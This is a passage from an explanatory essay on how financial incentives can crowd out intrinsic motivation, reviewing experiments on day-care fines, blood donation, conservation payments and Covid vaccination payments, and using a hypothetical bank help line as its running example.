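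Forecasters do worse on the size of an effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effect well, but forecasters tended to overestimate the size of effects. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

### Friedman's objection

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that anyone can predict behaviour from incentives alone. As Econlib quotes him, an incentive "is powerless to affect behavior if it is not first perceived". Even if people notice it, the designer has to know how they will interpret their situation. An economist may design a rule to make one action the best choice, but people may misunderstand the rule, or understand it and see a better option that the economist missed. Friedman thinks behavioural economists make this mistake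 too, because they assume everyone shares the same errors.

The forecasts for the 1-cent payment fit his argument well. The experts agreed most about a bonus of 4 cents per 100 points and disagreed most about 1 cent per 1,000, because they had to guess whether workers would see the smaller payment as a small reward or an insult. The instructions were only a few lines long and workers had only one thing to do, whereas an agent on the help line has many more options, including several that her manager would not think of.

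But designers need less than Friedman asks for, because they often need to predict only the average response. If interpretations vary unpredictably from person to person, some of the variation may cancel out in a large group. The 0.77 correlation shows that people can sometimes predict an average without knowing what each individual is thinking. Friedman's objection is strongest where most participants share an interpretation that the designer has not thought of, as the Swiss residents may have done. Designers can guard against this by asking people how they understand a rule and by trying it out.

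### What a designer can learn before launch

Suppose the bank wants to pay agents for each problem solved instead of £1.50 per call. If it surveyed them on whether the new payment would motivate them, it would mostly learn what they think is respectable to say. It would do better to ask what they think the bank will pay for, whether anything about the scheme offends them, and how a colleague might raise her total without helping anyone. Their answers could expose a misunderstanding or a loophole, but would not show how many agents would use the loophole.

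Forecasts are most useful for choosing between versions of a scheme. The bank could describe five versions to ten or so people, including some agents, and ask each privately to predict the results. The average prediction would probably be a better guide than the opinion of the most senior or most confident person. The predicted gain is likely to be too high, so the bank should not base a budget on it.

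A trial can measure the size of the response, and even a small number of pay levels can be informative. DellaVigna and Pope fitted this formula to the average scores at 0, 1 and 10 cents per 100 points:

score = ((b + m)/c)^(1/33)

Here *b* is the bonus per point, *m* is the worker's motivation without a bonus, and *c* is a constant that sets the scale. The value they found for *m* was tiny, so a tenfold increase in the bonus raises the score by about 7%, a factor of 10^(1/33). The formula predicted a score of 2,116 at 4 cents, and the workers scored 2,132. At a tenth of a cent it predicted 1,893, and they scored 1,883. On this evidence, a designer who has tested three levels of one kind of bonus on a simple task can predict scores at other levels without asking workers about their motives.

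The formula would not have predicted the effect of a gift or a donation to charity. A ten-minute task also leaves out much of what happens in a job. At Safelite the gain from piece rates kept growing for a year, and part of it came from people joining and leaving. In Rajasthan the gap in attendance narrowed over several years. A month's trial at the bank would be too short to show changes like these.

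A trial of incentives also has to count the people who cheat. DellaVigna and Pope dropped 48 workers who scored above 4,000 points, because a pilot had shown that nobody could physically score more than 3,500 and these workers were probably using software to press the keys. That was sensible in a study of effort, but a bank would lose the evidence it most needed if it dropped agents who reported impossible numbers of solved problems.

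## When a reward weakens motives people already had

In the model of the bank's help line, an agent's intrinsic motivation, *m*, stayed the same whatever bonus the bank paid. Economists usually assume this without saying so. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, call the assumption separability, meaning that the money on offer and a person's other reasons for acting add up. Crowding out is a failure of separability in which the bonus lowers *m*, so the bank gets less extra effort than it expected, or even less effort than before.

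Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at the White House in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran until eight or nine in the evening, and when the chairman suggested continuing on Saturday, nobody objected. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and Saturday meetings almost disappeared. Schelling recalled that a sense of accomplishment and importance had been reward enough. Another possible explanation is that once Saturday work cost money, the people in charge had a reason to finish on Friday.

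Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experimental studies, mainly games for real money in which each player's choices affected what others earned. They found that crowding out was common.

### Two ways to lose a motive

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan explain crowding out by a loss of autonomy, the feeling of choosing one's own actions. Someone who solves puzzles for fun may start to see them as a job once she is paid, and lose interest when the pay stops. In an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, children under two readily helped an adult reach an object. After the researchers began to reward them with a toy, they helped 40% less often. Close supervision and arbitrary deadlines can spoil an enjoyable activity in much the same way, which suggests that feeling controlled weakens motivation whether or not money is involved.

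A payment can also change how people understand a situation, so that they see a duty as a purchase. Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, though a moderate one made them more willing. Nobody was controlling them, but the small payment led them to consider whether the job was worth the money instead of whether to do someone a favour, and the sum was too low.

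These explanations suggest different precautions. If an agent on the help line values her autonomy, the bank could pay her a bonus but let her decide how to handle each call, and it should worry about strict scripts even if it pays no bonus at all. If the danger is that she will see helping customers as something the bank buys by the piece, her freedom matters less than whether the payment looks like a price or a thank-you. (A payment may also change her opinion of the managers who offer it, which is a separate matter.)

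It also matters whether the change lasts after the reward ends. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who come from the United States and Colombia, write that they eat much more pasta now that they live in Italy. If they go back to potatoes and arepas when they return home, only their situation changed, but if they keep eating pasta, their tastes changed. Similarly, a manager who abolishes a bonus has to see how employees then behave to learn whether it changed their motives or only their situation.

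### Any payment, or a larger one

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish two forms of crowding out. Categorical crowding out comes from the presence of a payment, whatever its size, while marginal crowding out grows with the payment.

Suppose an agent has only one task and her effort equals *b* + *m*, where *b* is the bonus and *m* is her own motivation. Without a bonus, *m* is 1. The table shows her effort if a bonus leaves *m* unchanged, if a bonus of any size cuts *m* to 0.6, and if *m* falls by 0.3 for each unit of bonus.

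| Bonus b | No crowding out | Categorical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| None, after a bonus of 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With categorical crowding out, a bonus of 0.2 lowers her effort to 0.8, because it adds less than the 0.4 of motivation it destroys. A bonus of 0.4 leaves her effort at 1, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 1.6. With marginal crowding out at this rate, a bonus never lowers her effort, but it raises it by only 70% as much as it would without crowding out. The last row assumes that her motivation does not recover when the bank withdraws the bonus. If it does, her effort returns to 1.

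A manager who paid a bonus of 1 and saw effort rise from 1 to 1.6 would probably conclude that the bonus had not crowded out any motivation, a mistake that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say researchers often make. The right comparison is with the effort she never sees, the 2.0 she would have got if the agent's motivation had survived.

The damage is worse if the agent also has a task that nobody measures. In the two-task model, a bonus of 0.5 for finishing calls left her effort on difficult problems at 0.33 and the value to the bank at 2.33. If the bonus also reduces her motivation *m* from 1 to 0.6, her effort on difficult problems drops to 0.07 and the value to 1.27, because she loses motivation for both tasks and the bonus makes up for it only on finishing calls.

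Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both forms from an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008), in which 192 German students chose how much to contribute to a shared project. Without a bonus, the average contribution was 37 units, 12 more than the 25 that students would have contributed if they cared only about their own earnings. In other versions, the highest contributor received a bonus. A low bonus made no significant difference. With a high bonus, the average was 53, only about 3 more than the 50 that purely selfish students would have contributed.

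Between the low and the high bonus, students' contributions rose by 0.31 units for each unit of bonus, whereas selfish students' contributions would have risen by 0.42. The difference is marginal crowding out. Extending the same line back to a bonus of almost nothing gives a contribution of 34.55, compared with the 37.04 that students contributed with no bonus. That gap is categorical crowding out, and it amounts to about a fifth of their generosity. This second estimate assumes that contributions rise in a straight line, which the experiment could not test with only two bonus levels.

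### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract did not specify what would happen to late parents. For four weeks the researchers only counted them. Then six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later these centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre each week.

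| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled the number of late pickups, and the number did not fall when the fine ended. Parents rarely came after half past four, and a baby-sitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine cost about as much as half an hour of baby-sitting.

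One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that the fine turned a duty into a purchase. Before the fine, parents saw a teacher who stayed late as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. Afterwards they saw her as providing a service at a price, and bought as much of it as they liked. To explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, the researchers had to add a rule of thumb, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

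The other explanation assumes that parents were entirely selfish from the start, so they had no guilt or generosity for the fine to crowd out. They did not know what the centre might do to people who were often late, and perhaps feared that it would exclude their child. When it introduced a small fine instead, they concluded that nothing worse would happen, and cancelling the fine did not bring the fear back.

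Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. A centre could test the second by promising parents, without introducing a fine, that it would never exclude a child for lateness. If late pickups also doubled there, it would suggest that parents had been punctual out of fear of exclusion rather than consideration. The study is therefore strong evidence that a small penalty can backfire, but much weaker evidence that it does so by destroying a sense of duty. The researchers also expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness, and noted that many American centres charge a much higher fee that rises with the length of the delay.

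Another experiment provided better evidence for categorical crowding out. Everyone received 60 shekels for answering 50 questions from an IQ test. Some participants could earn an extra 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and others were offered no bonus. Those offered 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one with no bonus. The tiny payment for key-pressing did not lower performance, but people probably take more pride in doing well on an IQ test.

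### Paying for what people enjoy

Psychologists usually test for this loss of interest with a two-session experiment. In the first session, one group earns money for an enjoyable task, such as $1 for each puzzle solved, while a control group does the same task unpaid. In the second, nobody gets paid. The researchers compare the groups in the second session because payment in the first may hide any loss of interest. If the previously paid group does less of the task than the control group, they conclude that the payment crowded out enjoyment.

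In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner pooled 128 experiments on rewards and intrinsic motivation. They looked at how much participants chose to continue the task when they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part reduced this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33. The result for praise fits the autonomy explanation, since praise can make people feel competent without making them feel controlled.

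Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks*, reviewed more than 100 such tests and doubted that they showed what psychologists thought. According to Madrian's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, which includes an interview with Esteves-Sorenson, the typical sample was only 15 people. That is also the median group size in the survey of 82 papers that Cala and colleagues cite. With 15 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.40, fewer than one experiment in five would detect it, and those that did would report an effect nearly twice its real size. Pooling many small experiments solves this problem only if those that found no significant effect are also published.

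Their second complaint is about what researchers measured. Suppose someone in the control group solves six puzzles in 30 minutes, and someone who used to get paid solves six in 20. The second person spent a third less time, which looks like a loss of interest, but solved just as many puzzles and worked faster. None of the tests in the review reported time, output and speed together, so a researcher could find harm or no harm depending on which measure he chose.

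The design also cannot separate boredom from disappointment. If people expected to be paid again and learn that they won't be, they may do less because they feel cheated.

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce ran their own test of this effect with people who had volunteered to taste and rate cookies in return for more cookies. Some learned on arrival that they would also receive 75 cents for each cookie they rated. In the first session they rated 62% more cookies than the control group and spent 29% less time on each, according to Madrian. When the pay stopped without warning, they still rated slightly more cookies than the control group and worked faster. Their ratings seemed sloppier, perhaps to get even. Another group, which knew from the beginning that only the first session would be paid, showed no harm either.

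One experiment on cookies can't overturn 128 others, but it was a fairer test than most of them. Cala and colleagues also found that incentives worked about as well on interesting tasks as on dull ones. The claim that pay regularly spoils enjoyable work now looks weaker than its reputation among psychologists suggests.

### After the incentive ends

*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports clear losses in voluntary cooperation after incentives ended, though not quite where the theory predicts. The paper covers eight experiments with 500 students in Switzerland. One student, acting as an employer, offered a wage. Another, acting as an employee, accepted it and then chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort was worth 35 to the employer and, after the first, cost the employee 7. A purely selfish employee would choose 1, but many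 chose more when the employer paid well.

In some rounds, employers could request a level of effort and attach a fine or bonus of up to 80 to it. That was enough to make a level of 12 worthwhile, since the eleven units after the first cost 77, but not 13, which would cost 84. When the fine or bonus covered the cost of the requested effort, about three quarters of employees gave exactly that much, most of the others gave the minimum, and almost nobody gave more.

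The researchers then took the fines and bonuses away, and compared these employees' average effort with that of others who had never had them.

| Who worked together | Never had incentives | After incentives ended |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who began with incentives | 4.24 | 1.84 |
| Strangers who began without incentives | 4.15 | 2.98 |
| The same pair throughout | 16.91 | 12.55 |

The second difference could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. In the last comparison, the pairs who had been given incentives ended up at about the same effort as before, so a manager who compared only before and after would have seen no harm. But the pairs who never had incentives kept improving.

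Most of the loss came from the employers, who offered lower wages after using fines and bonuses and got less from employees in return. Employees who did more than the minimum responded to a good wage as strongly as ever. However, Gächter and colleagues estimated that, among strangers offered a wage of 200, 64% would do the minimum after incentives, compared with 47% of those who had never had them. If the bank dropped its payment per call, its managers might therefore do more harm by expecting the worst of their agents than the payment had done. They could repair much of the harm by treating the agents well.

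Other studies of what happens when payments stop have had mixed results. When Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019) replaced a piece rate with a single payment, performance dropped. Some of the men cut their effort sharply, while women kept working well. *Do financial incentives crowd out intrinsic motivation to perform on standardized tests* (2018) reports that pupils who had been paid for a test did better than other pupils on the same test a year later, when no one was paid. Sen, Huffman and Loewenstein surveyed people before and after two experiments that paid them to lose weight, and found no evidence that their intrinsic motivation had fallen, although this finding relies on self-reports.

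### Paying people to do good

The best-known argument about crowding out concerns blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared the United States, which paid many blood donors, with Britain, which did not. As IZA World of Labor explains, he argued that payment would attract poorer people who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis (sorting) and drive away people who gave blood to help others (crowding out).

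The early evidence for these claims was poor. The economist Mario Macis writes that it came from uncontrolled studies of non-random samples, and later from the kind of hypothetical questions that Lacetera distrusts. Field studies of actual donors have since pointed the other way. Freakonomics' *Is Paying for Blood a Good Idea After All* quotes a review that Macis wrote with Lacetera and Robert Slonim. Of 19 rewards, all but a free cholesterol test increased donations, and more valuable rewards had larger effects. The 15 rewards with data on blood safety showed no effect on it.

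The largest experiments support the review. *Rewarding Altruism* describes one that involved nearly 100,000 people, in which larger rewards again brought in more donors. Donations dipped immediately after the offer ended because people had changed when they donated, but a researcher who stopped counting then could have mistaken the dip for lost motivation. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer offered rewards to some of more than 10,000 past donors over three months. Lottery tickets raised donations, which did not fall afterwards. In Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues found that only the more valuable rewards worked (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, 2012). Categorical crowding out would predict this, but small rewards may also be too small to get anyone to a clinic.

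The studies are good evidence against Titmuss's claim about safety, at least for the rewards they tested. They also show that the rewards increased donations overall, but this doesn't rule out crowding out. Donations could rise even if some donors cared less, just as effort rises to 1.6 in the table above. Also, Titmuss was writing about selling blood, whereas most of the rewards in these studies were gifts or vouchers.

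Lacetera and Macis have since looked for crowding out more directly. In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026) asked 31 people whether they would accept an electric shock in return for a donation to a charity of their choice. The donation ranged from $0 to $20, and the researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's tolerance. In one phase participants received no money themselves, and in the other they could receive up to $10. They made 6,492 choices in total, and each person knew that the computer would pick one of their choices from each phase and carry it out.

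People accepted the shock more often when the payment to themselves was larger, but the payment also made them less sensitive to the size of the donation. Steward and colleagues conclude that money for oneself and money for others have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. This pattern could appear even if people cared about the charity as much as before. Someone who would take the shock for $10 will accept whether the charity gets $4 or $20, so his answers stop depending on the donation. The researchers reply that the pattern also appears for offers that many people still refused. That supports their conclusion, though participants accepted about 81% of all the offers that included any money.

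Some offers in the paid phase included a payment of $0, which made them identical to offers in the unpaid phase, but people generally accepted them less often than the unpaid ones. The only difference was that other offers in the paid phase came with money, so this looks like categorical crowding out. People may have compared the $0 offers with the ones that paid, or they may have started to think of the shocks as paid work. The effect seemed stronger in people who went through the paid phase first, but with only 31 participants, Steward and colleagues treat that as only suggestive.

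Conservation provides the best evidence on what happens after payments stop. Many countries pay landowners to protect forests or rivers, usually for a fixed period, and critics fear that owners will care less about nature once the money runs out. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other people who live off natural resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payments increased conservation, and on average there was no loss after they ended. But Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them* notes that many of the 16 experiments were short and took place in controlled settings. Some measured the lasting effect only minutes after the last payment.

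A programme in Uganda paid landowners in randomly chosen villages for two years to keep their forests and plant native trees. Six years after the last payment, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, offered 753 landowners a choice of six packages of tree seedlings. Eucalyptus grows faster and earns money sooner, but native trees are better for the soil and groundwater. On average, people chose packages with 60.6% native seedlings in villages where the programme had offered payments and 57.5% in the other villages, a difference that was not statistically significant.

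If the groups were about the same size, the margin of error on that difference was roughly six percentage points, and probably more because people in the same village tend to behave alike. The trial could have missed a small loss of motivation, but a large one is unlikely. Fewer people in the villages with payments reported planting any trees in the past year (31% against 40%), but almost the same share reported planting native ones (12.2% against 12.8%).

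In Colombia, Steimanis and five co-authors found no crowding out of either motivations or donations among people whom a real payment programme had dropped.

### Who has the most to lose

The case for harm is strongest when a designer offers a small reward for something people already do out of duty or interest. Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where the harm appears while the reward is still on offer. There is much less evidence of lasting damage, since the blood donors and the Ugandan landowners showed none years or months later. The theory explains little about ordinary dull work. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that their experiments involve sharing and cooperation, where people have existing motives to crowd out, and are not much of a guide to cleaning hotel rooms.

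People also differ in how much motivation they have to lose. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite experiments that measured people's motives separately and found more crowding out among those who cared more to begin with. Consistent with this, field studies found that Goette and Stutzer's lottery tickets worked best on less motivated donors, and that payments for conservation had the most effect on people who had been conserving little.

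A bonus can raise average effort even when it makes the most motivated people work less. Suppose effort equals motivation plus any bonus, half of the bank's agents have a motivation of 1 and half have 0.2, and any bonus cuts everyone's motivation by 40%. A bonus of 0.3 raises the effort of the less motivated agents from 0.2 to 0.42 but lowers that of the more motivated ones from 1 to 0.9. Average effort rises from 0.6 to 0.66, so the managers would call the bonus a success, although the agents who cared most about customers are now doing less for them.

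## What a reward tells people about the designer and themselves

An agent on the bank's help line who learns that difficult calls now carry a bonus will probably wonder why. She may conclude that the calls are worse than she thought, or that her managers doubt she would take them otherwise. Her conclusion can change what she does, even though the bonus is worth the same to her whatever the managers intended. A designer's intentions can therefore affect behaviour under a fixed reward rule, but only through participants' beliefs about those intentions.

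### Why a bonus can be bad news

In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the economists Bénabou and Tirole modelled a designer who knows more about a task than the participant does. Suppose the bank opens a complaints desk and asks an agent to move there. Her manager knows whether the work is pleasant, but she doesn't. Colleagues may have told her something about it, and the manager doesn't know what she has heard.

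Say the move is worth 10 to her, because the experience will help her career. The burden of the work is 6 if the desk is pleasant and 14 if it is unpleasant. She has heard nothing about the desk and thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she expects a burden of 10 and is just willing to move without a bonus.

The manager now offers her a bonus of 2. If she read nothing into it, she would compare 12 with 10 and accept. But she may consider why he is offering it. If the desk were pleasant, he would expect her to have heard good things about it and would see little need to pay extra. If it were unpleasant, he would expect her to have heard complaints and might add a bonus in case she refused. The offer therefore suggests that the desk is unpleasant. If she becomes sure of that, she compares 12 with 14 and turns him down. He now has to offer a bonus of at least 4.

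A manager who foresaw all this would not have offered 2. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, among the bonuses a fully rational manager would choose, a larger one always makes the agent more likely to do the task, because otherwise he would save money by offering the smaller one. So in their model, a bonus that puts people off at once is a mistake. But a bonus can do damage after it ends even if offering it was not a mistake. Suppose the manager offers 5 and the agent accepts. When he withdraws the bonus, she compares 10 with 14 and leaves, although she was willing to do the task unpaid before he offered her anything.

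She would have found out about the desk by working there anyway, but her pessimism can spread to tasks she has not tried. A child whose parents pay her to do maths homework may conclude that physics homework is dull too. Similarly, parents who threaten a severe punishment for smoking reveal that they expect their child to find it tempting. He may obey at home, where they can catch him, but become keener to smoke where they can't.

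The argument also applies when the manager knows something about the agent's ability. A large bonus for success then suggests that he doubts she will succeed without one. He can show confidence by offering a smaller bonus, sometimes with a higher fixed salary, which would be wasted on someone he expected to fail.

The theory applies only when the designer knows something that the participant doesn't and is more inclined to pay when the news is bad. Pupils, patients and new recruits often have to rely on what others know, but Safelite's experienced windscreen fitters already knew how hard the work was, so they had little to learn from a piece rate. If designers tend to reward people they think well of, a reward is good news and can strengthen motivation.

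The model also implies that an outsider can easily misjudge bonuses. Managers have the most reason to offer large bonuses to people who would be least likely to work without them. Someone comparing departments might therefore find the least effort where bonuses were highest and conclude that bonuses reduce effort, even if every bonus had raised it.

### Imposed limits and threatened fines

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how people respond to an employer who does not trust them. A player acting as the employee had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the employer received two points for each one. Before the employee chose, the employer could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum. The minimum varied between groups, and employees stated what they would give with and without it.

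| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given when the choice was free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum helped the employer only when it was 20 points, high enough for the extra points from selfish employees to outweigh what others held back. If all employees were selfish, any minimum should have helped, because they would give nothing without one and exactly the minimum with one. An employee who had meant to give 25 points could still give 25 under a minimum of 10, at the same cost to herself. If she gave less, it must have been because of how she saw the employer's decision. Most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

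The evidence from ordinary jobs is less striking. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?* describes a field experiment, with data from nearly 3,000 households, that found little evidence that control backfires. The workers repaid good treatment, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

A threatened fine lets us look more closely at what an employer seems to intend. *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003) reports an experiment in which an investor and a trustee, who never met, each received 10 units of money. The investor could send any part of his 10 to the trustee, and the researchers tripled whatever he sent. He also said how much he wanted back, and the trustee could then return any amount she liked. If he sent everything and she returned 20 of the 30 units, each ended up with 20.

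In one version the investor could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units if she returned less than he asked. The fine was too small to make a selfish trustee return more than 4.

| Situation | Pairs | Average sent | Share of the tripled sum returned | Investor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 6.5 | 40.6% | 11.3 |
| Fine available, investor did not threaten it | 15 | 8.7 | 47.6% | 13.8 |
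| Fine available, investor threatened it | 30 | 6.8 | 30.3% | 9.2 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended up with less than the 10 units they could have kept by sending nothing. Trustees whose investor had waived the fine returned a larger share than trustees whose investor never had one, even though both groups faced the same payoffs. They apparently did so because they knew the investor could have threatened them and had chosen not to. With only 15 pairs in which the investor waived the fine, the size of this difference is uncertain.

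The investors who waived the fine also sent more money, and trustees might have returned more for that reason alone. But the trustees knew only how much the investor had sent, how much he wanted back and whether he had threatened a fine. When Fehr and Rockenbach held the amounts sent and requested constant, the threat still reduced the amount returned by 4.56 units.

The threat of a fine did harm mainly when the investor demanded more than a fair share. Returning two thirds of the tripled sum left the players equally well off. If an investor asked for that much or less, the threat lowered the share returned from 43% to 35%, a drop that could be due to chance. If he asked for more, the threat lowered it from 60% to 22%, and 46% of the threatened trustees returned nothing.

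The researchers then ran the experiment with 50 new pairs and showed the investors how trustees had behaved before. Thirty-four of the 50 investors still threatened the fine. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that the investors wanted to punish cheats even at some cost to themselves. A designer may therefore keep a rule that backfires, even after seeing evidence that it does, because he thinks offenders deserve punishment.

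### Pay and the look of a good deed

A reward can also change what other people conclude about the participant. In a later model, from *Incentives and prosocial behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006), people can be motivated to do a good deed by the value they place on the deed itself, by payment and by the wish to look good. Onlookers see the deed but not the motive, and payment makes the motive harder to guess.

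Suppose the time and discomfort of giving blood leave a donor 2 worse off, but onlookers conclude that he is generous, and the gain to his reputation is worth 3 to him. He comes out 1 ahead, so he donates. The blood service then starts paying donors a small sum, which attracts people who care nothing for patients but live next door to the clinic. Nobody can tell them apart from him. If two of them turn up for every generous donor, onlookers may give him only a third of the credit, and his reputation gain falls from 3 to 1. He now gets 1 plus the payment, so he stops donating if the payment is below 1.

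If all the generous donors leave, onlookers have no reason to credit any donor with generosity, so the reputation gain falls to zero. The service would then have to pay at least 2 to get him back. In the full model, payment can reduce good deeds over a wide range, and only very large payments produce more good deeds than no payment.

In studies of actual blood donors, nearly all the rewards tested increased donations rather than reducing them. The T-shirts and vouchers may have attracted too few people who gave for the reward to spoil anyone's reputation. Some donors may also have cared little about what others thought.

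According to the model, payment should work better when nobody is watching, because a donor then has no public reputation to lose. Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested this in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), in which people earned donations for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys. Some also earned money for themselves. Some worked in private, while others had to tell the other participants afterwards what they had done. Without pay, people pressed more in public than in private. Pay increased effort in private but made no significant difference in public.

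This result fits the theory, but people working in public may already have been pressing about as fast as they could, leaving little for the money to add. Privacy may not remove the problem completely either. Bénabou and Tirole allow for people who judge what kind of person they are by what they do, so a donor who takes the money may think less of himself even if nobody else knows.

Charities seem to share this worry, since they sometimes play down the gifts they offer donors. *The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* suggests that this is often a mistake. In three experiments with 2,203 adults and an appeal to 22,468 former students, making a reward more prominent increased giving more among people who had little wish to help. A charity might do better to advertise the gift to people who have never given and mention it quietly, if at all,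 to its regular supporters.

In *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) argue that payment should not reduce the reputation people gain from some good deeds. People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others, so vaccination isn't clear proof of generosity even without payment. In terms of the example, if a vaccinated person's reputation gain is 1 without payment and stays at 1 with it, even a tiny payment makes vaccination more attractive. Their experiment supported this prediction.

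Their argument covers only what the participant's choice reveals. A health agency presumably knows more about a vaccine than the public does, so people could still take an offer of money as a sign that the vaccine is risky. Vaccination is therefore a good test of whether people treat payment as bad news.

### Paying people to be vaccinated

In 2021, researchers in Sweden offered 1,131 randomly chosen people 200 kronor (about $24) to have a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, and offered 3,888 others nothing. The money raised uptake by 4 percentage points. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues then used the national vaccination register and two surveys to look for harm from the payments (*Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, 2023).

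The researchers found no harmful effects. People who had received the offer were no less likely to have a second dose, for which they were not paid. They were as likely as the others to think the vaccine safe, to trust the people providing it and to feel a duty to be vaccinated. For all 21 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a harmful effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. It made no difference whether people heard that researchers or the public health agency had helped to run the scheme.

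Schneider and colleagues also recruited 3,062 people in American states that had paid for vaccinations, 62% of whom had not known about their state's scheme. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received a description of it, and about five days later they were no less willing than the rest to have another dose. However, the Swedish participants included few people strongly opposed to vaccination, who might have been the most suspicious of an offer.

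Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025), in *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, studied 513 suspicious people, all unvaccinated adults in Los Angeles County who said in mid-2021 that they did not intend to be vaccinated or were not sure. The researchers asked a random half whether they would consider getting vaccinated that week at no cost, and 25% said yes. They asked the other half the same question with a payment of $500, then $100, then $50, and finally no payment.

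| Question | Share who would consider vaccination |
|---|---|
| No cost, no mention of payment | 25% |
| $500 | 43% |
| $100 | 19% |
| $50 | 13% |
| No payment, after the questions above | 11% |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that the idea of payment deterred about 14% of participants (25% minus 11%). After these questions, participants asked about payment were more likely than the others to call the vaccine unsafe (50% against 41%) and to deny that people have a responsibility to be vaccinated (59% against 49%). In a later interview, a 44-year-old compared a local shop's $50 offer to selling yourself for people to test.

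The design makes the 14% hard to interpret. Participants had just seen a hypothetical offer fall from $500 to nothing, and some may have said no out of disappointment or in the hope of a higher one. Only the comparison group heard the words "at no cost", which may have reassured some of the 25% of participants who worried about having to pay. These explanations account less easily for the change in beliefs about safety, which is what one would expect if people took payment as a sign of risk. But the experiment measured only what people said they would consider, and did not check whether they got vaccinated.

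Other studies show a similar difference between what people say and what they do. Immunization Economics' *Cash incentives may reduce COVID-19 vaccination intentions in some contexts* reports that hypothetical cash offers reduced intentions to be vaccinated by up to 22% in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, though not in Tajikistan. In *Incentives to Vaccinate*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and Meier offered real money to some of 5,324 people. A guaranteed $20 raised vaccination rates by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. They found no harm to later vaccination, and the participants' relatives became more likely to be vaccinated.

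Real payments do not always work, however. In *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*, Chang, Jacobson and colleagues offered unvaccinated members of an American health plan for people on low incomes $10 or $50 to get vaccinated, and vaccinations did not rise overall. The money may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have persuaded some people and put off as many others.

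The best evidence from recorded vaccinations that financial incentives can do harm comes from a trial covering all 41,548 adults in a German city. Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination*, found that the offer had no direct effect on the people who received it, but made others in their households less likely to have a booster. This contradicts the result for relatives in the trial by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, and it is not clear why.

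*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review of the research, found little evidence that payments reduce vaccination. That still seems the best judgement about people who receive the offers, at least where most of them trust the vaccine. Payments may well do harm among people who distrust it, but much of the evidence for this comes from answers to hypothetical questions.

### When people believe the stated aim

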